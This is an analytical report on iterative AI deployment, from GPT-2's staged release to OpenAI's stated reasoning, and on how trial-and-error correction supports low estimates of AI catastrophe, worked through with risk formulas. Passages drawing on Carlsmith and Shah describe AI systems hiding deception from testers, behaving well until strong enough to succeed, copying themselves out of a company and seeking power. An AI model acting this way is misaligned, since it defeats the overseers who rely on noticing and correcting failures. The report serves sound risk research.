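# Iterative deployment and learning from small failures as a reason for low estimates of AI catastrophe

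## What iterative deployment is and why it is said to keep risk low

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps, each somewhat more capable or more widely available than the last, and using what the developer learns from one step in the next. OpenAI states it as a principle of its safety work. The practice affects estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe because its defenders expect small failures to show developers what to fix before any system is powerful enough to cause a disaster from which nobody recovers.

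In this report, a *step* is one widening of exposure, either a new model or a wider use of an existing one. Use inside the company counts, because a model used only by its developer's staff can already do damage. A *catastrophe* is an outcome after which no correction is possible, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A *fault* is anything in a system or its safeguards that can cause a harmful failure, and it may go unnoticed for a long time before it does. A *precursor* is a small failure with the same cause as a possible large one. Many small failures are not precursors. For example, an early language model that wrote about fires burning under water had a defect worth fixing, but fixing it did not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

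### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

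By May OpenAI had turned its refusal into a procedure it called "staged release", in which it would release a family of models gradually, giving people time after each stage to assess the models and the effects of releasing them. It released a second, larger size and shared the two biggest with partners in AI and security research. A third size followed in August and the full model in November. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on the ways of releasing such systems, counts four sizes over nine months and explains the gaps as time to monitor malicious users and study potential harms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, likewise says the intervals gave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

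OpenAI did learn from those intervals. Its August update reported Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Automatic detectors of machine-written text reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable one would need 99.9% or better. The company had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model could only delay its spread. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but added that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. A sequence of releases is iterative, rather than merely slow, only if the result of one step can stop the next.

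OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. The Cornell team's credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full one. The last increase was only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI cited this as a reason for the release. Some findings weighed against releasing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 on chosen texts to produce synthetic propaganda, and OpenAI had found that larger models' output was harder to detect. But the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

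GPT-2 is a limited example of iterative deployment because OpenAI published its weights, which are the model's parameters, and nobody can recall a published file. Any useful caution had to come before each publication. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and switch it off, but the weights can still leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI began hosting it.

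### OpenAI's reasoning from 2023 to 2025

By 2023 OpenAI was applying the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI systems generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. It therefore proposed deploying less powerful versions first and continuing to learn from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt, and governments time to regulate, while the stakes were still fairly low.

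Iterative deployment lets the developer learn about its system and society learn to live with it. The argument that catastrophe is unlikely depends mainly on what the developer learns, though a better prepared society presumably helps where the danger comes from people misusing AI. The document also contains two reservations that later summaries tend to omit. The company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. And an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, which would leave less time to learn between steps.

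OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) was more practical. The company tests its systems before release, and had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, but it held that laboratory testing can reveal only so much and that no one can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a system. So OpenAI releases each system to a gradually larger group, watches for misuse, and bases its safeguards on what people actually do with the system.

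OpenAI had some evidence for this. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This supports learning from release, since the company had thought hard about misuse beforehand and still worried about the wrong things. However, the lesson concerns misuse by people, and it comes from models far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

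OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds a premise about how AI develops to the argument. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a discontinuous moment, when systems would jump from toy problems to changing the world. If so, developers can learn little from today's systems about the one that matters, and can only practise for that moment by handling weak systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI had since come to see the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the next system will resemble the current one, faults included, and the way to make it safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI therefore concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

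If AI progress is discontinuous, releasing a powerful new model is a gamble, but if progress is continuous, developers can learn from the release. OpenAI observed that people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as either a setback for safety or a chance to learn, depending on which kind of progress they expected.

### Brundage's objection

OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of discontinuous thinking about AGI. In March 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reported objections from Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement. Brundage said that the GPT-2 release had "foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", with the company releasing the model in increments and sharing lessons at each step. He said that none of this had rested on thinking of AGI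 as discontinuous.

The 2019 posts mostly support his account. They give misuse as the reason for caution, and their definition of staged release could, with small changes, define iterative deployment. OpenAI's description has some support too. By November 2019 language models larger than GPT-2 were already out, and OpenAI still kept to its schedule to offer a "test case" to the developers of future powerful models, which was practice for a later occasion. But the company was practising gradual release, so the example fits the continuous picture at least as well as the discontinuous one.

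Brundage's other complaint, which matters more for risk, was that the post set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and otherwise just keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Developers who believe they learn from release can still choose where to put the burden of proof. They can release each model unless there is evidence of danger, or hold each model back until there is evidence of safety. These policies lead to different decisions when evidence is thin, as it nearly always is with a new kind of model. If no harm has been observed, developers following the first policy would release the model, while those following the second would still have to ask how thoroughly anyone had looked for harm.

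Hindsight makes this worse, because GPT-2 did no great harm and the caution of 2019 now looks silly, which makes new warnings easier to dismiss. Jack Clark, another author of the announcement, later drew a different lesson from it. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes his comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right.

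OpenAI has since taken on some of the burden itself, at least in writing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to the public.

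### A chain of five links

None of these documents sets the argument out in full, but it is not hard to assemble. To get from "we release in steps" to "catastrophe is unlikely", one needs something like the following:

1. Capability grows gradually, so that each system resembles the one before it.
2. Dangerous faults first appear in small form, as precursors.
3. Someone in a position to fix the faults notices them.
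4. Developers fix them before the next large gain in capability.
5. The fixes still work on stronger systems.

Gradual growth is the premise that OpenAI defends most openly and critics attack most often. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that capabilities could jump again in future systems, as Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. His remark suggests that the company no longer takes gradual growth for granted, but it does not refute the premise, since a jump on one task can be part of a smooth rise across many.

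Even perfectly gradual growth in AI capabilities would not guarantee that dangerous faults start small. A burglar whose lock-picking improves a little every week may open no doors for months and then suddenly open most of the doors in the street, with no warning to the householders. Anyone who expects small failures to come before large ones therefore needs an argument beyond the claim that AI progress is continuous.

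Whether a company notices failures depends on how it releases its model. A developer that hosts its model can see how people use it, while one that has given the weights away sees only what reaches the news. Use inside the company can also expose faults, as it did with a long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Once a developer notices a fault, it has to fix it before the next advance. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that this might at some point require AGI developers to slow down together.

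The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has questioned whether the fixes last. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, his reply to the 2025 statement, he argued that safety methods may stop working at about the moment when failures become far more dangerous, because growing capability is a key cause of both. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, from July 2026, he added that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb."

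GPT-2 is well known as a first case, but it tests very little of this chain. OpenAI looked for serious misuse and did not find it, so there was no dangerous fault to fix and no chance to see whether a fix would still work on a stronger model. The episode did show that a developer can hold a model back, gather evidence and use it in deciding on the next release. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He grants that the full model's effect turned out to be "nothing", but says that nobody knew this beforehand and that the purpose of releasing it in steps was to find out.

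### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who argue about iterative deployment often have different claims in mind. The weak claim is that learning from release lowers the risk of catastrophe, compared with building the same systems in private and releasing them all at once. The strong claim is that learning from release makes the risk low. The weak claim holds if developers find and repair *some* dangerous faults through release, provided that the releases do not add more danger than they remove. For the strong claim to hold, they must find and repair nearly all of the dangerous faults.

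Learning from release can fix most dangerous faults and still leave many in place. Suppose that AI progress is gradual, that nine in ten dangerous faults first appear in small form, that developers notice nine in ten of those and fix nine in ten of the ones they notice in time, and that nine in ten of the fixes hold on stronger systems. These numbers are invented and rather generous. Multiplied together, they give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so learning from release would deal with about two thirds of the dangerous faults, a large benefit, and leave about a third. The remaining risk also depends on how many faults there were to begin with and how likely each is to end in catastrophe, which this calculation doesn't estimate.

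Most informed critics accept the weak claim, or something close to it, and dispute the strong one. Mowshowitz agrees with iterative deployment "at the current margins", given proper precautions, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He thinks that releasing models does more good than harm for now. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that "the time for trial and error is over." The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* carried his argument that advanced AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the approach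 "guarantees periodic failures", on a scale that grows as systems get more capable.

A defender of iterative deployment can accept Robinson's claim that periodic failures are guaranteed, since developers using the method learn from failures. The disagreement is over how large the failures will be. The method works as intended if they stay well below the level of catastrophe until developers have dealt with their causes, but it ends in catastrophe if their size grows faster than developers can remove those causes.

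A few critics reject even the weak claim. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public." He has a point that the public is exposed to harm while developers learn. But this would refute the weak claim only if the exposure did more harm than the learning prevented, or if developers could learn as much from closed tests. The misuse of GPT-3 differed from what OpenAI had prepared for, which is some evidence that they could not.

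OpenAI's published position is more cautious than its slogans. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and new training methods, and warned against assuming that current training produces well-behaved AI by default. It uses several safeguards so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. It also said that the risks of some future model might be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, OpenAI would probably test the model in secure settings, and might restrict it to trusted users or release only tools that the AI had produced. These statements imply that fixes may not carry over to stronger systems. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely because developers learn from release is therefore claiming more than OpenAI does in these statements.

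## How low estimates of AI catastrophe depend on this premise

Few people have published both a low probability of AI catastrophe and their reasons for it. Rohin Shah is the clearest example of someone who cited learning from small failures. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2019 and now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Some professional-grade forecasters have given much lower figures than his, but those figures depend on the premise less than one might expect.

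### Rohin Shah's estimate

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the transcript of an August 2019 interview, Shah guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by pursuing goals of its own against humans. He assumed no further help from longtermists, the people who work on AI safety mainly for the sake of the far future. The implied risk of about 10% is low only by the standards of safety researchers, and Shah said he might count as a pessimist among the general public.

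Rohin Shah's weightiest reason for optimism was that he expected AI to develop gradually, so that systems would fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that cause extinction, and researchers would fix the underlying problems rather than hack around them. For example, he said, a great deal of research on fairness followed after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts that humans use, and he doubted that real systems would resemble the single-minded maximisers in the classic arguments for risk. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, wrote that his optimism rested largely on gradual development and on researchers correcting problems (Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*).

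Shah said that if he believed AI would go from below human level to far beyond any human within a week, he would put the chance of doom at 70%, "maybe more". He trusted this number even less than his others because he couldn't picture such a world. Still, by his own account, most of his optimism would disappear if there were no time to correct anything.

Shah thought that extinction would almost certainly involve an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, less harmful attempt. Another researcher replied under Bergal's post that people might notice deception early but wrongly believe they had fixed it, and that only one developer would have to make this mistake. Shah agreed that this could happen, but he hoped that shareholders, governments, laws and ordinary human caution would make it unlikely.

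He also warned readers not to take the 90% too seriously. On another day he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. The figure excludes the risk of people misusing AI. If longtermists' work halved the risk, he would put it at about 1 in 20.

When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, interviewed Shah again in December 2025, he still relied on people correcting problems, but no longer gave this as his first reason. He began with the lack of any compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. For example, developers train models by reward on tasks lasting perhaps a week or a month at most, so he would expect a badly trained model to grab short-term rewards rather than plan to take over the world. He then said that people will see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He added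 that the fixes must still work once a system becomes powerful enough to take over, and that success with current models is not much evidence that they will. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised his view as "plausible but unlikely".

### The forecasters' estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of forecasting short-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, a wider category that includes disasters humanity would survive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance of catastrophe.

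*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why the two groups disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers chose the sceptics partly for the quality of their reasoning, so their reasons help to explain the tournament's low estimates.

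The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of living people would not count, though nobody could correct that outcome either. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and their final answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%.

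Most of the written argument was about when powerful AI will arrive, whether it will have goals that give it a reason to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society will respond to danger. Learning from failures comes under the last of these. One sceptic, whom the organisers called James, compared humanity to an immune system. He expected people to respond if an AI did something bad, so a bad incident would not by itself raise his estimate. Others expected testers and hackers, including some working for governments, to probe any critical system severely. Some thought governments had become more likely to regulate AI since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

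The plainest statements of the trial-and-error argument came from the concerned participants, when the organisers asked them to summarise the sceptics' case. One wrote that people would "make progress by trial and error" before anyone built an AI able to defeat humanity. The sceptics themselves said that humans would probably solve the problem of controlling AI, but they put at least as much emphasis on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real examples behind the theory, and the short time until 2100.

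At least one sceptic, "Blake", put the risk of catastrophe at about one in a thousand without much confidence that people would correct problems with AI. He said in a recorded call that he didn't know whether people would invent adequate safeguards in time, and guessed that the effort would be "haphazard and partially effective". The other man on the call, "Wesley", thought that things would be fine if researchers learned to oversee systems more capable than themselves and to deal with systems that only pretend to be aligned. If they did not, he put the chance of survival at about 50%. He could not see how anyone who doubted the safeguards could put the risk at one in a thousand. The two men had similar expectations of how well people would correct AI, but disagreed about what would happen if people failed.

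Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of the six cited the growing response of policymakers and the public to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more achievable. So people on both sides treated correction as a reason for a lower estimate, though the two groups' medians remained more than a hundredfold apart.

### Believing in trial and error without giving a low estimate

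Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects researchers to learn a great deal from trial and error, and disagrees with the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point. He still considers the risk of catastrophe substantial. Researchers could learn a great deal without learning enough to prevent a catastrophe, and they may have little time to learn. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI capabilities will probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.

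We also can't infer a company's estimate from its support for iterative deployment. Someone could accept OpenAI's case for the practice whether they think the remaining risk is 0.1% or 20%.

### Where correction enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's estimate makes it possible to see how much difference correction makes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the route to catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070. In shortened form they are:

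1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would serve those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
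4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned each claim a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true. He multiplied the six probabilities to get an overall estimate of about 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

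Carlsmith considers correction mainly under the fifth claim, where he asks whether people will notice and stop AI systems that are already seeking power. He thinks they might well. A frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, or even worldwide bans that once seemed out of the question. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's view that, if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic.

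But he thinks relying on this is overoptimistic, because people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. For example, penalising a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems may also misbehave less often where someone would catch them, so developers could mistake better concealment for success. Even if cautious developers hold back, less cautious ones may not.

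Because the estimate is a product, it changes in proportion to the fifth probability. If correction were half as likely to fail as Carlsmith thought, his original 5% would become 2.5%. If it were half again as likely to fail, the result would be 7.5%. The same changes would turn a 10% estimate into 5% or 15%. To get from 5% down to the sceptics' 0.12% by this factor alone, one would have to divide his probability of failed correction by about 42. (The two figures also have different dates and different definitions of catastrophe, so this only gives a sense of scale.)

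Correction should arguably also lower the third and fourth probabilities, because developers who learn from early systems may find safe ones easier to build and may refuse to deploy unsafe ones. If learning halved all three probabilities, this premise alone would reduce the estimate from 5% to about 0.6%.

However, there is a risk of counting the same optimism three times. The fifth probability applies only if the fourth claim is true and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that case developers have failed to correct something important, which is a reason to doubt that they will correct the next problem, but the damage would also be a very strong warning. It isn't obvious which consideration should weigh more, but the confidence in correction that people had before the damage shouldn't simply carry over.

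### One loop for many dangers

Carlsmith's argument and Shah's 2019 estimate both concern AI systems with goals of their own, but learning from release could also reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. If a criminal tries to use a model to write malicious software, the developer may spot the attempt and block it. If an AI agent accidentally deletes a customer's files, the developer can restrict what agents are allowed to do. Developers can respond to misalignment in a similar way, for example by studying how a model deceived its testers and changing the training. In all three cases, somebody notices a small failure and changes the system before a larger one happens.

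Other reasons for optimism tend to apply to fewer kinds of catastrophe. For example, even a good argument that AI will not want to harm people does not address the risk that a terrorist will use AI to harm them.

Suppose that misuse, accident and misalignment each carried an independent 8% risk of catastrophe if nobody corrected anything. The combined risk would be about 22%. Someone using separate arguments to justify an estimate of 1% would have to show that each risk was about a twenty-fourth as large. A correction loop that reduced all three risks by that factor would justify the estimate by itself.

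Learning from small failures may not work equally well against all three dangers. A fraudster usually has to act, which leaves evidence to find, but an AI with bad goals might behave well until it is strong enough to succeed, as Shah acknowledged in 2025. Anyone who relies on this one premise to discount all three dangers will underestimate all of them if it is wrong.

### How confident one has to be

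A simple formula separates confidence in correction from the danger that remains if correction fails:

estimate = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Here *w* is the probability that the loop works, *a* is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and *b* is the risk if it does not. "Works" means that developers find and fix enough dangerous faults to bring the risk down to *a*, so *w* is not the share of faults they fix. A developer who reliably fixed two thirds of dangerous faults might still have a loop that does not work.

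Suppose *a* is 0.1%. The table shows how large *w* must be for an overall estimate of 1%, and what the estimate becomes if *w* is only 90%. These inputs are illustrative.

| Risk if the loop fails (b) | w needed for an estimate of 1% | Estimate if w is 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 81.6% | 0.59% |
| 20% | 95.5% | 2.09% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 5.09% |

If uncorrected AI is as dangerous as Wesley thought, with *b* at 50%, then someone who estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe has to be more than 98% sure that the loop will work. Even 90% confidence gives an estimate of about 5%.

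Whatever *a* is, the chance that the loop fails cannot be greater than the estimate divided by *b*, because *a* cannot be less than zero. For the sceptics' median of 0.12%, with *b* at 20%, the limit is 0.6%, so a person with that estimate would have to be at least 99.4% sure that the loop would work. Blake, who expected haphazard safeguards, was plainly not that sure. If he had given the loop a 10% chance of failing, his estimate of about 0.1% would have required *b* to be no more than about 1%.

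Shah's figures fit the same formula if we treat a sudden jump in capability as the only way the loop could fail. With an overall risk of 10% and *b* at 70%, he could have given such a jump at most a one-in-seven chance. If he had given it 5%, it would have contributed 3.5 percentage points to his estimate, and the risk with gradual progress would have been about 6.8%. His figures are therefore compatible with substantial risk even if AI develops slowly enough for people to correct problems.

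The formula has only two cases, but a real loop could work only partly, for instance by catching nearly all misuse and missing deception. One can add intermediate cases, each with its own probability and risk. An estimate near zero still requires the bad cases to be very improbable or to carry little risk.

### The reply that uncorrected AI is not so dangerous

Sceptics answer that *b*, the chance of catastrophe if the correction loop fails, is small for reasons unrelated to correction. If *b* were 1% and *a*, the chance of catastrophe if the loop works, were 0.1%, the estimate would be only 0.55% even if the loop had a 50% chance of working. The premise would then matter much less, and evidence that developers are slow to fix problems would hardly change the estimate.

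The sceptics' main reason for their low estimates was that killing everyone is very hard. One noted that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live by subsistence in rural areas, so more than 7 million people would survive even if everybody else died. Others thought an AI would be as likely to be benevolent as malevolent, or saw no good argument that it would want humanity gone. The concerned participants replied that an AI far cleverer than humans could find methods humans cannot imagine, and change the world so much that remote places were no longer safe.

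The survival of remote villages lowers the probability of extinction, but it does much less to lower the probability that humans permanently lose control, since an AI could control the world without killing everyone. The sceptics' estimates depend heavily on the outcome being estimated. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe.

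The time frame also matters. Nearly all the participants expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median sceptic put the chance of this at 90%. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance of a serious bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes included extinction, but also a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so not all of them would be permanent. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the disagreement was about when such harm would come.

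Some of the sceptics' reasons for a small *b* therefore apply only to extinction, or only to this century. Someone worried about a permanent loss of human control cannot simply use their 0.12% for that risk. To justify an estimate that low, they would need other reasons to think that an uncorrected AI would leave humans in charge, or they would need to be very confident that developers will correct it.

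## How much risk each release may carry and how fast faults must be fixed

Anyone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe below 1% because developers learn from each release is estimating the total risk over many releases. Tiny risks at each release can add up to a substantial total, since any one of them could cause a catastrophe. The total depends on the risk of the first release, the number of releases, how quickly danger grows as systems become more capable, and how much of that danger developers remove along the way.

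### The same risk at every step

In the simplest case every step carries the same risk. Let *p* be the per-step risk, meaning the probability that a step leads to catastrophe provided that no earlier step did. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through N of them is (1 − p)^N, so

total = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each release carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk over 50 releases is 4.9%. Keeping the total under 1% would require a risk of about 0.02% per release, or one in 5,000. For small risks, the total is close to the number of releases times the risk of each, so such claims are easy to check mentally.

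If every step carries the same probability p of catastrophe, the average wait for one is 1/p steps, which is 1,000 steps at 0.1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. Engineers call 99.9% reliability "three nines" and 99.99% "four nines". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that under a constant hazard, each extra nine makes a civilisation last ten times longer on average. Any constant risk above zero still ends in catastrophe if it is repeated for ever.

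A risk limit that sounds strict for one company in one month can also permit a large total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, and gives 1% a month as an example. The economist Li Gan calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that a hazard of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. If five companies each ran at the cap for a year, and any of them could cause the catastrophe, the total would be about 45%.

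### What counts as a step

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable language models are. *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-4 ranked first on this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. At that rate of roughly seven changes a year, 50 steps would take about seven years.

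This count is only a guide, because the 17 steps varied widely in size. Some were very small, since Epoch treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. By contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability over its predecessor than earlier releases had been over theirs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore gave less weight than before to the good behaviour of earlier models as evidence about the new one.

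One could also count every notable model instead of only the leaders. Epoch's index covers 168 models released since January 2023. If each carried a 0.1% risk, the total would be about 15%, compared with 1.7% for 17 leading models at the same rate. But the way models are counted doesn't change the actual risk, and most of the 168 were well behind the leaders and presumably carried much less risk. Dividing one step into ten smaller ones leaves the total unchanged only if each carries about a tenth of the risk. Anyone using the formula therefore has to choose the unit before estimating p for it. Applying the risk of a major new model to every minor update makes the total far too high, while applying the risk of a minor update to each major model makes it too low.

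A single model can also account for several deployment steps. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to its own staff and then to a small set of outside customers, and decided against general release because of the model's large jump in capability. When it later made another model, Claude Fable 5, generally available, it noted that this opened new pathways to harm. But Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent, and in that role the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the company's risk assessment. Counting steps only from public release would leave out this internal use.

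Counting only the leading model's risk leaves out the companies just behind it, which add more risk if their number grows. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which each actor with access to a civilisation-ending technology carries the same small yearly risk. If a fixed number of actors gave civilisation a median lifetime of 600 years, growth of 1% a year in their number would cut it to about 190. AI companies won't multiply smoothly at 1% a year, but the calculation shows that the world's total risk can rise even if each company's risk stays constant.

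The total risk depends on time as well as the number of steps. Gan distinguishes *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties, from *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given strength in use. State hazard builds up month by month even if no company releases a new model. So p in the formula above must include everything that could go wrong before the next step.

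### When developers fix faults between steps

A constant p leaves out learning, which is the purpose of iterative deployment. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the same formula for the risk from several AI subsystems that might each cause an unacceptable outcome, and calls the formula naive. If developers caught one system competently trying to copy itself out of the company, they would probably watch all similar systems more closely, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

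Two more quantities add this to the formula. *Hazard growth*, g, is the factor by which the risk per step would grow at each step if nobody fixed anything. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of the existing hazard that developers remove between steps. If a step carries a 0.1% risk and g is 1.5, the next step would carry a 0.15% risk without any fixes. If developers remove half the hazard (c = 50%), it carries 0.075%.

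If g and c stay the same, the risk changes by the same factor every time:

r = g(1 − c)

Numbering the first step 0, the risk at step k is

p_k = p₀ · r^k

where p₀ is the risk at the first step. The risk shrinks from step to step if r is less than 1. Rearranging g(1 − c) < 1 gives the condition on the correction rate:

c > 1 − 1/g

If the risk would otherwise grow by half with each release, developers have to remove more than a third of it each time for the risk to fall. If it would double, they have to remove more than half. If they remove exactly those fractions, the risk per release stays the same, and the total risk climbs as it did with a constant p.

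The table starts from a risk of 0.1% at the first step and sets g at 1.5. The values are illustrative.

| Correction rate (c) | Factor per step (r) | Total over 20 steps | Total over 50 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.20 | 17% | close to 100% |
| 30% | 1.05 | 3.3% | 19% |
| 33.3% | 1.00 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With a correction rate of 50%, the per-step risks never add up to more than 0.1% ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 0.4%. With a rate of 20%, the total reaches about 17% after 20 steps. The first ten steps contribute only about 2.6%, so the series would look safe for a long time, but the twentieth step alone carries a risk of about 3.2%.

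The total risk is most sensitive near the threshold. Over 50 steps, raising the correction rate from 30% to 40% cuts the total from 19% to 1%. Two people who agree that developers fix "about a third" of the danger between releases could therefore reach estimates nearly twentyfold apart.

It also matters whether the correction rate is per step or per year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. In its calibration, a year of safety research at the usual pace leaves later models with about 36% of the hazard they would otherwise have, a correction rate of 64% a year. With about seven steps a year, that is about 13% per step, which keeps the danger from rising only if it would otherwise grow by less than about 15% from one leading model to the next.

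The scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same rate of learning and gives a 75% probability of catastrophe, with three quarters of the hazard falling in the second half of capability growth. The paper sets this rate by fitting its model to a judgment that the risk is 75%, so the scenario is not independent evidence that developers learn too slowly. It does illustrate how steady, worthwhile safety research can fall behind.

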